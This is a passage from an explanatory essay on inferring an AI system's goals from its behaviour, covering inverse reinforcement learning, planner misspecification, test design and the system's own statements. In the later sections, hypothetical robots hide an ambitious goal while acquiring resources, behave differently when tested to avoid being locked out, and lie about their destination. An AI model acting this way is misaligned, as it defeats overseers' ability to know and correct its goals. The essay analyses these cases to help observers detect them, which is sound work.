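| Cyber-attacks, 20 goals | 0.80; 27 | 0.05; 1,040 | 1.00; 5.6 | 1.00; 330 |

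Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does well only on the taxi task. On the larger tasks it usually can't finish solving the planning problem, and with 20 goals it does no better than chance. The version in the fourth column needs to see the agent's whole path beforehand, so an observer couldn't use it while watching. Plan recognition is the most accurate method on every task, but it takes 3 to 12 times as long as the limited-planner method. It looks like the better choice for an observer with enough time, except when plans fail permanently. Most of these tasks don't allow permanent failure, so the table hardly tests what the limited-planner method does best. The times for the two inverse reinforcement learning columns are only roughly comparable with the others because those methods ran on a different computer and in a different programming language.

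The method worked fairly well with real people. Five volunteers received goals and acted on them, and the method ranked the true goal first in 79 per cent of the maze runs and 73 per cent of the block runs. But it can fail badly if the observer misjudges how the agent estimates distance to the goal. In the block task, it was right 77 per cent of the time when the observer assumed the estimate that the agents used, and 33 per cent of the time when the observer assumed a cruder one that counts the goal's unmet conditions.

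### Every reward fits every policy

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had to choose a model of the planner before they could infer a goal. It would be better to infer both the planner and the goal from behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't determine either. They assume the observer already knows the system's whole policy and has a perfect model of the environment, so more data wouldn't help.

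In their set-up, a planner p is a function that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. A planner p and a reward R are *compatible* with the policy π if p(R) = π. Their first theorem states that for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward, including R.

So the robot that goes to room A may want to reach B but have a planner that takes it to A regardless. McGregor and colleagues reached a similar result by keeping the planner optimal and inventing a goal and an environment to fit the policy. Here, the observer can choose any goal and invent a planner that turns it into the observed policy.

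Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, which fit any policy and are useless as explanations.

| Planner | Reward | What it implies about the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: follows the observed policy whatever the reward | Zero for everything | It wants nothing, and goes to A anyway |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It likes each move for its own sake and doesn't care about A |
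| Reversed greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else | It dislikes every move it makes, and always makes the one it dislikes most |

The last pair is the second one with both signs reversed, and the same reversal works on a sensible explanation. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that does for each reward what p would do for its opposite, so −p(R) = p(−R). Then −p(−R) = p(R). The same behavior therefore fits a robot that wants to be in A and takes the shortest route there, and a robot that wants to stay out of A but chooses so badly that it always does exactly what the first robot would do.

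These two explanations predict the same action in every situation, so the observer can't tell them apart by moving the walls or locking the doors. Even a perfectly rational system leaves some doubt about its reward, but the right tests can reduce that doubt. Here, no test of behaviour can, so an observer who assumes nothing about the planner can't know the robot's goal, even after seeing everything the robot would ever do.

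### What the ignorance costs

Someone who wants to help the robot may not need to know its reward exactly, so long as no choice turns out too badly. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how badly a policy can turn out by its *regret*, which is the value of the best possible policy minus the value of the one chosen:

Reg(π, R) = V*(R) − V(π, R)

A theorem from earlier work on corrupted reward signals can be used to show that, whatever policy the helper chooses, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest possible regret.

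This follows from considering the reward R for which the best and worst policies are furthest apart in value. The helper's regret under R is the best value minus the value achieved. Under −R every value changes sign, so the worst policy becomes the best, and the regret is the value achieved minus the worst value, both measured under R. The two regrets add up to the difference between the best and worst values, so at least one of them is at least half that difference.

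For example, suppose the robot values one of rooms A and B at 1 and the other at −1, and the helper doesn't know which is which. Carrying the robot to A gives a regret of either 0 or 2, the maximum. Choosing the room by coin toss gives an expected regret of 1 whichever room the robot prefers, and no policy can guarantee less.

### Why the simplest pair need not be the right one

Observers already needed a preference for simple explanations to reject the goal "do exactly what this policy says", but that preference does not rule out the indifferent planner, even though the planner looks contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output, and show that the degenerate pairs of planner and goal are always close to the simplest pairs that fit the behavior.

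Running the planner in a compatible pair on its reward gives the policy, so the policy's shortest description is at most slightly longer than that of any compatible pair. Adding a short instruction to the policy, such as "ignore the reward and do this", turns it into a degenerate pair. The shortest description of that degenerate pair therefore can't be much longer than that of the shortest compatible pair.

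Suppose "take the shortest route to A" takes 40 bits to encode and "ignore all rewards and take the shortest route to A" takes 48. An observer who halves the weight for each extra bit favours the sensible pair by 256 to 1. As with the two observers in the rectangular room, watching for longer won't change these odds, because both descriptions predict the same behaviour.

For a more complicated system, simplicity may favour the indifferent pair instead. A person might have 20 strange habits, each of which may be something she likes or a mistake she keeps making. A sensible pair has to record which habits are which, and that takes 20 bits that are not in her policy. The indifferent pair just lists what she does, which takes 8 extra bits, so simplicity favours it by 2¹², or about 4,000 to 1.

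Armstrong and Mindermann think that people are like this. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account of someone's planner has to measure such effects and also count them as mistakes. People disagree about which effects are mistakes, and one person may change her mind after hearing an argument. If this is right, a sensible pair contains many choices that the behaviour doesn't settle. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as any pair can be, but they only conjecture that sensible pairs are more complex.

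The proof also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a language could encode the sensible planner-reward pair as the single symbol "0" and give every other pair an enormously long encoding. They exclude such languages by requiring short programs for a few basic operations, such as running a planner on a reward or reversing a sign. How to define a "reasonable" language is an open problem.

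Even an ordinary choice of language can change which description is shortest. If the language has a command for finding the largest number in a list but none for the smallest, "choose the highest-valued route, where A is worth 1" is shorter than "choose the lowest-valued route, where A is worth −1". If it has only a command for the smallest, the second description is shorter, and an observer who favored the shortest description would conclude that the robot hates A and fails to avoid it every time.

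Adding a penalty for running time doesn't remove the degenerate pairs, since the indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy. Insisting on a simple reward or a simple planner doesn't help either, because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward and the greedy pair has a very simple planner. Requiring the reward and the planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but someone could still meet this requirement by combining the indifferent pair in some situations with the greedy pair in others.

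### Where the observer can get a planner

People can judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they did not learn from behaviour alone.

Observers most commonly assume that the system is nearly rational. Suppose an observer thinks a robot is equally likely to want to be at A or to want to avoid it, and gives a 0.99 probability that the robot plans well and 0.01 that it is a reversed planner, which chooses the actions that worst serve its goal. The robot keeps going to A. This soon rules out a good planner that wants to avoid A and a reversed planner that wants to be there. The other two combinations predict the visits equally well, so the odds between them stay at 99 to 1 however many visits the observer sees. If the prior is right, the observer is right to be confident that the robot wants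 to be at A, but that confidence depends on the prior about planning as well as on the visits.

In practice, "nearly rational" usually means rational apart from random slips, which describes people poorly. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person in a grid who can't see more than four steps ahead. She goes to a small reward at the bottom because the larger one at the top is too far away for her to plan for. An observer who assumes random slips concludes that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. In random decision problems and a simulated driving task, using the wrong planner model caused far larger errors in the inferred rewards than the irrationality itself did. An observer who knows what kind of mistake a person makes can sometimes learn more from her than from a perfect planner.

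An observer could instead learn the planner from tasks where the goal is known. If the robot's work order names A and it goes to A, the observer can reject the reversed planner, which would have stayed away. If the robot turns correctly at the fork in 18 of 20 such trials, the observer can also reasonably estimate how often it slips. But this works only if the robot has adopted the goal on the work order. A robot that wanted to defy its orders and had a reversed planner would have behaved the same way. The observer must also assume that the robot plans the same way when it has no orders. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) describes how Shah and others tried to learn people's biases from their behaviour across similar tasks and concluded that this is hard to do without prior knowledge.

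Armstrong and Mindermann propose stating the missing assumptions openly. They call these assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as a mistake, and compare the problem to David Hume's claim that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. One candidate assumption is that the steps inside a system's program show what it is trying to do.

In their example, Alice and Bob are playing poker. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat it only if he holds both of the remaining tens, which is very unlikely. But Bob has been betting as if he has an excellent hand. Alice calls his bet. She may want to win money, and expect to win because of the cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and expect to lose because of how he has been betting. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but she calls in both cases. An observer who can read her program would see either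 a version that calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above a half, or one that calculates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below a half.

This separates the two explanations only if the variable called "chance of winning" really represents her chance of winning. Something has to connect the symbols in a program, or the activity in a brain, to what they are about. The observer no longer needs an assumption about mistakes, but now needs one about what the variable represents, which may be easier to check.

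### Small errors in the assumed planner

Whichever assumption the observer adopts, its planner model will be slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in the planner model can produce a large error in the inferred goal. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, when the functions rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs are about 0.5 apart.

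One of their theorems covers every planner whose policy changes smoothly with the reward, including Baker and colleagues' formula. If β is 1 and a robot at the fork values A at 0.01 more than B, it turns north 50.25 per cent of the time. If it values A at 0.01 less, it turns north 49.75 per cent of the time. An observer who misjudges how often it turns north by half a percentage point may therefore get its preference backwards. Considering only large rewards doesn't help, because a large reward may consist almost entirely of parts that don't affect behaviour.

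An observer who is wrong about the discount factor γ can also infer the wrong reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for going straight to A. It can also stop at a charging socket on the way, which gives it 18 for reaching the socket and −19 for the next step, into A. If its γ is 0.90, stopping is worth 18 − 0.90 × 19 = 0.90, which is less than 1, so it goes straight to A. An observer who thinks γ is 0.89 calculates 18 − 0.89 × 19 = 1.09, expects a robot with this reward to stop, and rejects the correct reward. Skalse and Abate prove that any error in γ, however small, can lead to an inferred reward about 0.5 away from the true one. They leave open whether the same is true of agents with the present bias described earlier.

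They prove a matching result for errors about how the world works. On a slippery floor, a robot that tries to move right may go straight right or along either diagonal, each with probability 1/3. A reward of 1 for each of these moves averages 1, and so does a reward of −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal, so the robot behaves the same way under both. An observer who thinks the floor is dry expects only straight moves, and so expects trying to move right to earn 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the results about γ and the environment should apply to most planner models.

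Getting β wrong is harmless if the observer has the whole policy. The inferred reward is then too large or too small by a constant factor, which doesn't change how it ranks policies. In the corridor, changing β affected how confident the observer was after one turn north, but the observer always favoured A. In an earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate found that a model with random slips is robust to many kinds of error, while a model of a perfectly optimal planner is robust to none.

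Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, although they also begin with a negative theorem. They construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the observer assumes. The only difference is that she overrates a tiny range of actions around the recorded ones, and only if her true reward is at the far end of the scale from the one the observer will infer. The observer's model of how she plans can then be arbitrarily accurate while the inferred reward is extremely wrong. They note that her bias has to match the observer's data exactly, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

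They then prove a guarantee for better-behaved cases:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed planners

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log ratio of the probabilities of the person's actions under the two planners. If she makes the right choice 90 per cent of the time and the observer assumes 80 per cent, it is 0.037. With c equal to 1, the average squared error would be at most 0.074. c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising some reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further never makes the action attractive again. Hong and colleagues found a three-by-three grid where the condition fails, because going up is the best move when the reward is low or high but not in between.

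The experiments included simulated people who were short-sighted, who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong, or who were still learning the task. They also included recordings of ten real people trying to land a simulated spacecraft, many of whom crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the planner model got closer to people's behaviour, the error in the inferred reward fell, and small errors in the model never produced a disastrous error in the reward.

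Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume only one reward fits the data best, and that they measure error by the distance between the numbers in two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the rewards are opposites. But the two sets of results are compatible. In Hong and colleagues' experiments, the observer knew the whole reward except for one number, either the value of the goal or the position of the landing pad, and none of the candidate rewards favored crashing. Skalse and Abate's theorems allow any reward, including one that gives 18 for reaching a socket and subtracts 19 for leaving it. Skalse and Abate agree that a shorter list of rewards might avoid their worst cases, provided that the true reward is on it. A rough model of the planner is therefore probably enough for an observer with a short and accurate list, but an observer who has to consider every possible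 reward can't rely on even a very good model.

### When a wrong planner model shows

Some errors are easy to see. If the observer assumes the system never acts at random, but it does, no reward fits its behavior. If every candidate goal implies far more mistakes than the planner model predicts, as with the mopping robot, either the list of goals or the planner model is wrong.

An observer who counts only the total number of mistakes can also miss a pattern in where they happen. Suppose the robot makes 100 moves on its way to and from A and gets 10 of them wrong, just as the observer expected. But it passed the fork 10 times, and all 10 mistakes happened there. If the mistakes were random, the chance of their all falling on those 10 moves would be about 1 in 17 trillion. The robot probably has a fault in how it plans at the fork, or a reason to go the other way that isn't on the observer's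 list.

The most troublesome errors don't show up in the observed behaviour, because a wrong reward compensates for the wrong planner. If the planner and the reward are both reversed, they compensate for each other everywhere, and behaviour will never reveal the mistake. The observer can still discover a mistake about the short-sighted person in the grid. Her walk to the bottom fits the observer's model well as long as the top reward is out of her sight. But if the observer moves both rewards to within four steps of her, she will nearly always choose the top one, although the model predicts that she will find them almost equally attractive.

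## Choosing tests that tell the remaining goals apart

Moving both rewards to within four steps of a short-sighted person is a simple test. The observer changes the situation so that the remaining explanations predict different behaviour, rather than waiting for revealing behaviour to occur. Some candidate goals can't be told apart this way. They are easiest to identify if we assume for now that the system makes no planning mistakes, so it always takes the best available action for its goal, given what it believes.

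### Rewards that no test can separate

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out which rewards fit the policy of such a system in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

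R lists the reward for arriving in each state, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor. P_π gives the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, and P_a gives them under action a. For each state, the condition compares following the policy with taking action a once and then following the policy.

A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies this condition. The corridor robot may go to room A because it values being there, or because it values nothing and happened to go that way. No number of tests can rule out the second explanation, since an indifferent robot may do anything. But the zero reward predicts nothing, which is a good reason to drop it. If the observer assumes that an indifferent robot picks at random between two moves, ten choices that all fit "A is better than B" favour that goal over indifference by 1,024 to 1.

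The scale and zero point of the rewards don't affect choices either. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying every reward by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to every state, leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment with those states. They therefore rescale each reward so that the worst state is worth 0 and the best is worth 1, which turns (1, 2, 3, 4) into (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). The added constant makes no difference only because the system goes on collecting it forever. If the robot's run ended when it reached a room, a bonus of 1 per step would give it a reason to delay getting there.

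A reward can also contain bonuses and penalties that cancel out, which is known as *shaping*. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot gets an extra 4.5 for entering the first square north of the fork, loses 0.5 for each step it waits there, and loses 5 when it leaves. Passing through is worth 4.5 − 0.9 × 5 = 0, and waiting first doesn't change the total, so the robot behaves as it would without these extras. They cancel only at this discount. If γ were 0.8, passing through would be worth 0.5, and the robot might take a detour to do it. Amin and Singh avoid this complication by letting the reward depend only on the state the system arrives in, so it can't include a penalty for leaving.

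An observer who wants to predict a perfect planner with a known discount can ignore all these differences.

### Goals that coincide in the situations seen

In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. It may value only x, or it may also value square y, though less, and go through y whenever a shortest path to x allows it. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour in that maze, but they predict different behaviour if the walls move. A second maze shows that y matters to the agent. A third shows that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away. If the discount factor γ is 0.9 and the agent stays at the square it reaches, y must be worth at least 0.9⁷ times as much as x, or about 48 per cent.

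Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity *experimental*, because a new environment can remove it. They call the ambiguity of units and of the zero reward *representational*.

### Beliefs traded against desires

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) describe a mouse on the middle of three squares. It can try to step left or right, but the floor is icy, so it moves the way it intends with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slides the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse tries to step right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70.

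Stepping right is the best choice whenever p and q are both above ½ or both below it. So if the observer doesn't know what the mouse believes, at least three explanations fit equally well.

| What the mouse wants | Its belief that the cheese is on the right | Its belief that it will move as intended | Its expected chance of success if it steps right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cheese | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
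| The cheese | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| To avoid the cheese | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.70 |

The last mouse resembles Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner, since it wants the opposite of what it appears to want. But its mistake is in its beliefs, which an observer can correct. Suppose the observer shows each mouse that the cheese is probably on the right. The first still steps right, while the other two now step left. If the observer then lets them learn how the ice really works, the second mouse goes back to stepping right and the third keeps stepping left. The three explanations predict the same behavior only if nobody tells the mouse anything new.

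### Subgoals that nearly every goal requires

Suppose the observer sees the robot charge its battery, collect the master key and download a floor plan. These steps would help it reach A, B or almost anywhere else, so the observer can be sure that the robot wants a charged battery without knowing why. Such steps are *convergent subgoals*, which systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue. The observer would have learned much more from seeing the robot collect a key that opens only A. The more uses a resource has, or the more easily a system can exchange it for something else, the less the observer learns about the system's final goal from seeing the system acquire it.

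Such steps also take up more of a system's time than one might expect. Suppose a robot has one of ten possible goals, each requiring the same three preparations and two further steps of its own. Only three of the 23 different steps are common to all the goals, but they make up three of the five steps the robot takes, whichever goal it has.

A system with an ambitious goal could keep preparing for a long time, because more energy, money or knowledge nearly always helps. If it wanted to hide that goal, it could do much of the work towards it while behaving just like a harmless system. Which goal the system has hardly affects predictions about its next few preparations, but it greatly affects what the system does once it has finished preparing. One test is to give the robot the charged battery, the key and the floor plan, and see where it goes. If it looks for a bigger battery, the observer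 still doesn't know what goal it is preparing for.

### How many tests it takes

Amin and Singh show that an observer who fully controls the environment can remove the experimental ambiguity with few tests. Suppose a building has eight rooms, and the robot's reward depends only on which room it is in.

1. The observer pairs up the rooms and lets the robot either stay where it is or move to the other room in the pair. Because the observer sees the robot's whole policy, including what it would do in each room, one test compares all four pairs. Three such tests find the best room, and three more find the worst.
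2. The observer sets the best room's value at 1 and the worst room's at 0. In each of the other six, the robot chooses between staying for good and taking a gamble that sends it permanently to either the best room or the worst.
3. The observer adjusts the odds and repeats the test. A robot in a room worth 0.3 accepts a gamble with a 0.5 chance of the best room and refuses one with a 0.25 chance, so the next test offers 0.375. Each test halves the remaining range for all six rooms at once, and seven tests bring the error below 0.01.

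That makes 13 tests, and with 1,024 rooms the observer would need only 27. In general, the number of tests grows in proportion to log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the error the observer will accept.

The assumptions are very strong. The observer must be able to connect any room to any other and set up the gambles, which Amin and Singh themselves consider unrealistic. The robot must have the same reward throughout, know how each new building works and plan perfectly in it. Knowing the building excludes mistaken beliefs like the mouse's, and planning perfectly excludes the reversed planner, so the result doesn't show that tests could settle either question.

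Amin and Singh propose a greedy method for a more realistic observer, who can only put up or take down walls. The observer keeps track of every reward that fits the behaviour so far, then chooses the maze guaranteed to rule out the most of them, whatever the robot does. They prove that this method needs only a logarithmic factor more mazes than the best possible strategy. Finding the best maze exactly is impractical, so in their simulations they compared ten randomly generated mazes each time.

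The simulated agents lived in a ten-by-ten grid with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. When the observer saw the policy in only one maze, its largest error in estimating any square's value was more than 5, even with the best single maze and settings that Amin and Singh tried. After 25 mazes, the greedy method had reduced this error to 0.27, while the better of two methods that chose mazes at random had reduced it only to 0.97, a level the greedy method reached after 16 mazes. An error of 0.97 can make a square worth 1 look almost worthless, so the choice of mazes mattered. However, the agents in these simulations planned perfectly, and the observer knew that they did.

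Sometimes the observer can't choose the tests. Amin, Jiang and Singh consider a machine that has to act for a person in a series of tasks. When it surprises her by acting worse than she would have, she shows it what she wanted. They try to keep the number of surprises low, so a mistake about her reward doesn't count if it never affects a task.

### Designing a building that reveals goals

In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) alter the environment before anyone enters it, so that whoever uses it will reveal their goal early. They introduced worst-case distinctiveness, the largest number of opening steps that plans for any two of the possible goals can share.

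In their example, passengers enter an airport and walk to either the domestic or the international gates. Each destination has several shortest routes, and a passenger can walk up to four steps straight ahead before having to turn. One well-placed barrier makes every passenger turn immediately. This reduces the measure from four to zero without lengthening the shortest route to either destination.

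To calculate the measure, Keren and colleagues imagine two agents that start together and go to different goals. The agents get a small discount for every step they take together, so the optimal joint plan keeps them together for as long as possible. The discount must be small enough that neither agent takes a longer route to get it. A discount below 1/c is always small enough, where c is the distance to the second most distant goal.

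In the corridor, rooms A and B are both five steps away, so the discount must be below 0.2. With a discount of 0.1, the agents share three steps and then separate at the fork, for a discounted total of 10 − 0.3 = 9.7. If they both turned north before separating, they would share four steps, but the agent going to B would need seven steps, and the total would rise to 12 − 0.4 = 11.6. The plan with the lowest total therefore gives a measure of three, as before, and C doesn't affect it.

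Keren and colleagues allow a redesign only to remove possible moves, and it must not lengthen the shortest route to any goal. No such redesign would help here, because each room has just one shortest route. Moving a door would help. Suppose builders close A's door and open another at the end of a new passage that branches off the corridor one step east of the start and runs four steps north. A is still five steps away, but its route now shares only the first step with B's, so the measure falls from three to one.

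This also helps an observer who allows for mistakes. If the robot makes the best move nine times in ten, and its mistakes are equally likely to be any of the wrong moves, the observer gives A a probability of 0.94 after one step east and one north. In the old building, the observer needed four steps to reach 0.90.

The original measure assumes that agents take optimal routes, that their actions have certain outcomes and that the observer sees everything. Later work relaxes each assumption. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents*, by Keren and colleagues, covers agents that take inefficient routes, whether naively or on purpose. If the corridor robot can waste two steps, it can conceal its goal for up to five steps in the old building and three in the new one. It might turn north at the old fork, then come back before committing to a route. *Goal recognition design with nonobservable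 actions* covers observers who miss some actions, and improves the design by placing sensors. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design problems* covers actions with random outcomes. In it, Wayllace, Hou and Yeoh (2017) point out that the first formal definition of the measure for such problems didn't match its intended meaning.

### Seeing whether the policy adapts

The tests so far are for finding out which goal a system has, assuming it has one. Kenton and colleagues use tests to find out whether it has a goal at all. They define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They contrast a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The firm would change its prices if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock would stay the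 same if the pipe were wider, so it blocks the pipe only by accident.

Putting a box against the wall would test whether the robot that circled the rectangular room was following the turning rule or trying to visit the corners. A longer rule could cover boxes too, and no finite number of tests excludes every such rule. But each new change to the room makes the rule longer, while the goal stays the same.

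In the mouse's case, the test has four steps.

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. For each one, identify the *mechanism* that determines it. The mechanism for position is the ice, with its probability p, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy.
2. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed and see whether the policy changes. If p falls from 0.75 to 0.25, stepping right gets the cheese only 30 per cent of the time, and a mouse that wants cheese should start stepping left.
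3. Disconnect an outcome from its consequences and repeat the test. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese and it stops responding to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.
4. Disconnect the choice from its effects. If the policy still responds to changes in the cheese's location when its choice makes no difference to anything, it isn't changing because of what the choice would achieve.

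The changes have to be large enough to alter what a rational mouse would do. If p falls only to 0.6, stepping right still gets the cheese 58 per cent of the time, so a perfectly rational mouse behaves as before. The mouse also has to know about the change, for instance from many trials on the new ice. An observer who changes the ice once, without warning, learns only what the old policy does on unfamiliar ice.

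Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies the decisions and the outcomes they serve, under five assumptions. The most demanding are that every agent responds optimally to each change, and that the observer can set each variable to any deterministic function of the variables that influence it. They also assume that agents with separate goals don't share an outcome. When a person and a robot work towards the same outcome, the procedure treats them as one agent.

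Kenton and colleagues argue that their test avoids two weaknesses in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents and devices. When a system makes a single choice between two options, the record of its behaviour is already so short that describing a goal can't shorten it. The comparison may also mistake a rock for an agent, because it considers only what a system actually does. Both criticisms seem fair, but Orseau and colleagues' observer can work from an old recording, while Kenton and colleagues' observer must be able to intervene.

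The result also depends on which variables the observer lists. If the list leaves out the cheese, the mouse will seem to value its position for its own sake. This is the familiar problem of the missing goal, and the observer can't learn from the procedure what to add.

### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone replaces a room's heater with a machine that cools the room when it is switched on. The existing thermostat will still switch it on when the temperature drops, and the room will keep getting colder. The thermostat's policy doesn't adapt, so Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent. But its designers would have designed it differently if they had known about the machine, so the thermostat and the process that created it do count as an agent when taken together.

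The same distinction applies to a program trained by reinforcement learning. Once training ends, its policy is usually fixed and won't respond to a change in what its actions do. Training it again in the altered world would produce a different policy, so Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent. A knee-jerk reflex is similar, because it might have been different if humans had evolved in a different world, but it won't change now.

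The observer can get either answer by drawing the boundary in a different place, but the two answers predict different things. To predict what this thermostat will do tonight with the new machine, the observer should consider the thermostat alone, which leads to the correct prediction that the room will be cold. The observer should include the designers when predicting what next year's model will do. "It keeps the room warm" describes what the thermostat is for, but it is a poor basis for predicting what the thermostat will do when the heater changes.

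Including how a system was created can also reveal influence that is missing from a diagram of the finished system. Kenton and colleagues discuss a proposal to have recommender systems maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of real clicks, so that they would have no incentive to change people's opinions. But if the designers fit that model to past clicks, a change in how people respond to recommendations will change the model and, through it, the system's policy. By the adaptation test, the system may then be influencing people in a goal-directed way. Building the model differently could avoid this, but the original diagram didn't show which method the designers meant.

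### When testing fails

Many tests are impossible to run. An observer with only a recording can't move the walls, and even one who controls the building may be unable to control what the system believes. Other tests are too dangerous. To find out whether a robot would lock everyone out if it had every key, the observer would have to give it every key. Testing it with one key is safer, but the result may be poor evidence of what it would do with all of them.

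A system may also respond to the test itself. Amin and Singh's method assumes that the robot treats each environment as if nothing else depended on its choice. Suppose the robot wants to be in B, each visit is worth 1, and the observer will lock B for good if it sees the robot go there. After a single test, the robot will make ten trips unobserved. It gets 1 in total if it goes to B during the test, and 10 if it goes to A, because it can then visit B on every later trip. A robot that knows this and doesn't discount the future much will go to A, and an observer who assumes the choice shows what the robot wants will wrongly conclude that it prefers A.

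Kenton and colleagues exclude by assumption a similar strategy, in which an agent chooses its policy to influence another agent's policy. They leave open which agents learn to do this. An observer who uses test results to decide what to do with a system gives that system an incentive to learn this strategy.

Repeating a test helps the observer rule out random slips, but not deliberate hiding. Suppose the observer thinks A and B are equally likely goals. If the robot never hides its goal but slips one time in ten, two visits to A raise the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.99. If the robot never slips, but there is a 0.2 chance that it knows about the tests and will hide a preference for B, one visit to A raises the probability of A to 0.83. The probability stays there after a hundred more visits, because a robot that is hiding a preference for B visits A every time. To do better, the observer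 needs a test that the robot can't distinguish from an ordinary trip, or evidence from something other than its choices.

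## Weighing what the system says about its goal

An observer who has run out of useful tests can ask the robot where it is going. The robot chooses its answers as well as its moves, so the observer can weigh an answer in the same way as a turn, by considering how likely a robot with each possible goal would be to give that answer.

Suppose the corridor robot has gone three steps east and turned north, so the observer gives A a probability of 0.90 and B 0.10. The observer asks where it is going, and the robot says "B". A robot bound for B would say this 95 per cent of the time. How much the answer should change the observer's probabilities depends on how often a robot bound for A would also say "B".

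| How often a robot bound for A says "B" | Ratio in favour of B | Probability of B after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 19 to 1 | 0.68 |
| 60 per cent | 1.6 to 1 | 0.15 |
| 95 per cent | 1 to 1 | 0.10 |

In the top row, B scores 0.10 × 0.95 = 0.095 and A scores 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, so the probability of B is 0.095 / 0.140, or 0.68. One word has outweighed a turn the robot has already made. In the bottom row, the same word does not change the probability, although robots bound for B are just as truthful as before. An observer therefore needs to know both how often robots bound for B tell the truth and how often robots bound for A say the same word.

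The calculation doesn't require the answers to be true, either. If robots always named the wrong room, the answer "B" would prove that this robot was going to A.

### Where the probabilities come from

The best source for estimating how often robots misstate their goals is a record of robots whose goals the observer already knew. If 100 robots had work orders for A and five of them said "B", the estimate is 5 per cent. But the record may come from days when nothing depended on the answer, and robots may answer differently when something does.

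Without a record, the observer has to think of reasons why a robot bound for A might say "B". Suppose 58 per cent of such robots hide their goal by always saying "B", and the rest say it by mistake one time in twenty. Robots bound for A then say "B" about 60 per cent of the time (0.58 + 0.42 × 0.05), as in the middle row. An observer who considered only mistakes would have used the top row and believed the robot.

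Asking again, like repeating a test, helps if the system sometimes misstates its goal by mistake, but not if it is hiding the goal. A second answer of "B" raises the probability of B from 0.68 to 0.98 in the first case and leaves it at about 0.15 in the second.

A robot that is heading for A but says "B" may be lying. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines lying as making a false statement while believing it to be false. The robot may instead be honestly wrong, for instance because the program that answers questions uses an old work order while the one that drives the wheels uses a new one. Or it may be telling the truth in words that the observer misreads, because its map labels the north room "B". Removing the robot's reasons to lie would address only the first problem, updating the work order only the second, and relabeling the map only the third.

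### When talk costs nothing

How likely a robot is to lie depends on what it could gain. Economists call a message *cheap talk* if sending it takes nothing from the sender and the listener can't check it. If the observer will open the door of whichever room the robot seems to want, the robot gains by naming the right room, so the observer can believe it. If the observer will lock that door instead, a robot going to room A wants the observer to think it is going to room B. But if robots always named the wrong room, the observer would learn to lock the other door. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its behaviour alone, the observer learns nothing useful from the answer.

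Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the general results for these two extremes. If the speaker and the listener want the same thing, there is an equilibrium in which the message reveals everything. If their interests are directly opposed, both do exactly as well in every equilibrium as they would if the message carried no information. Even shared interests don't guarantee communication, because a speaker has no reason to choose words carefully for a listener who ignores them.

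Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied the cases in between. They found that the speaker in effect divides the range of possible truths into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth. Lecture slides from Columbia University include a version of their model that is simple enough to work through.

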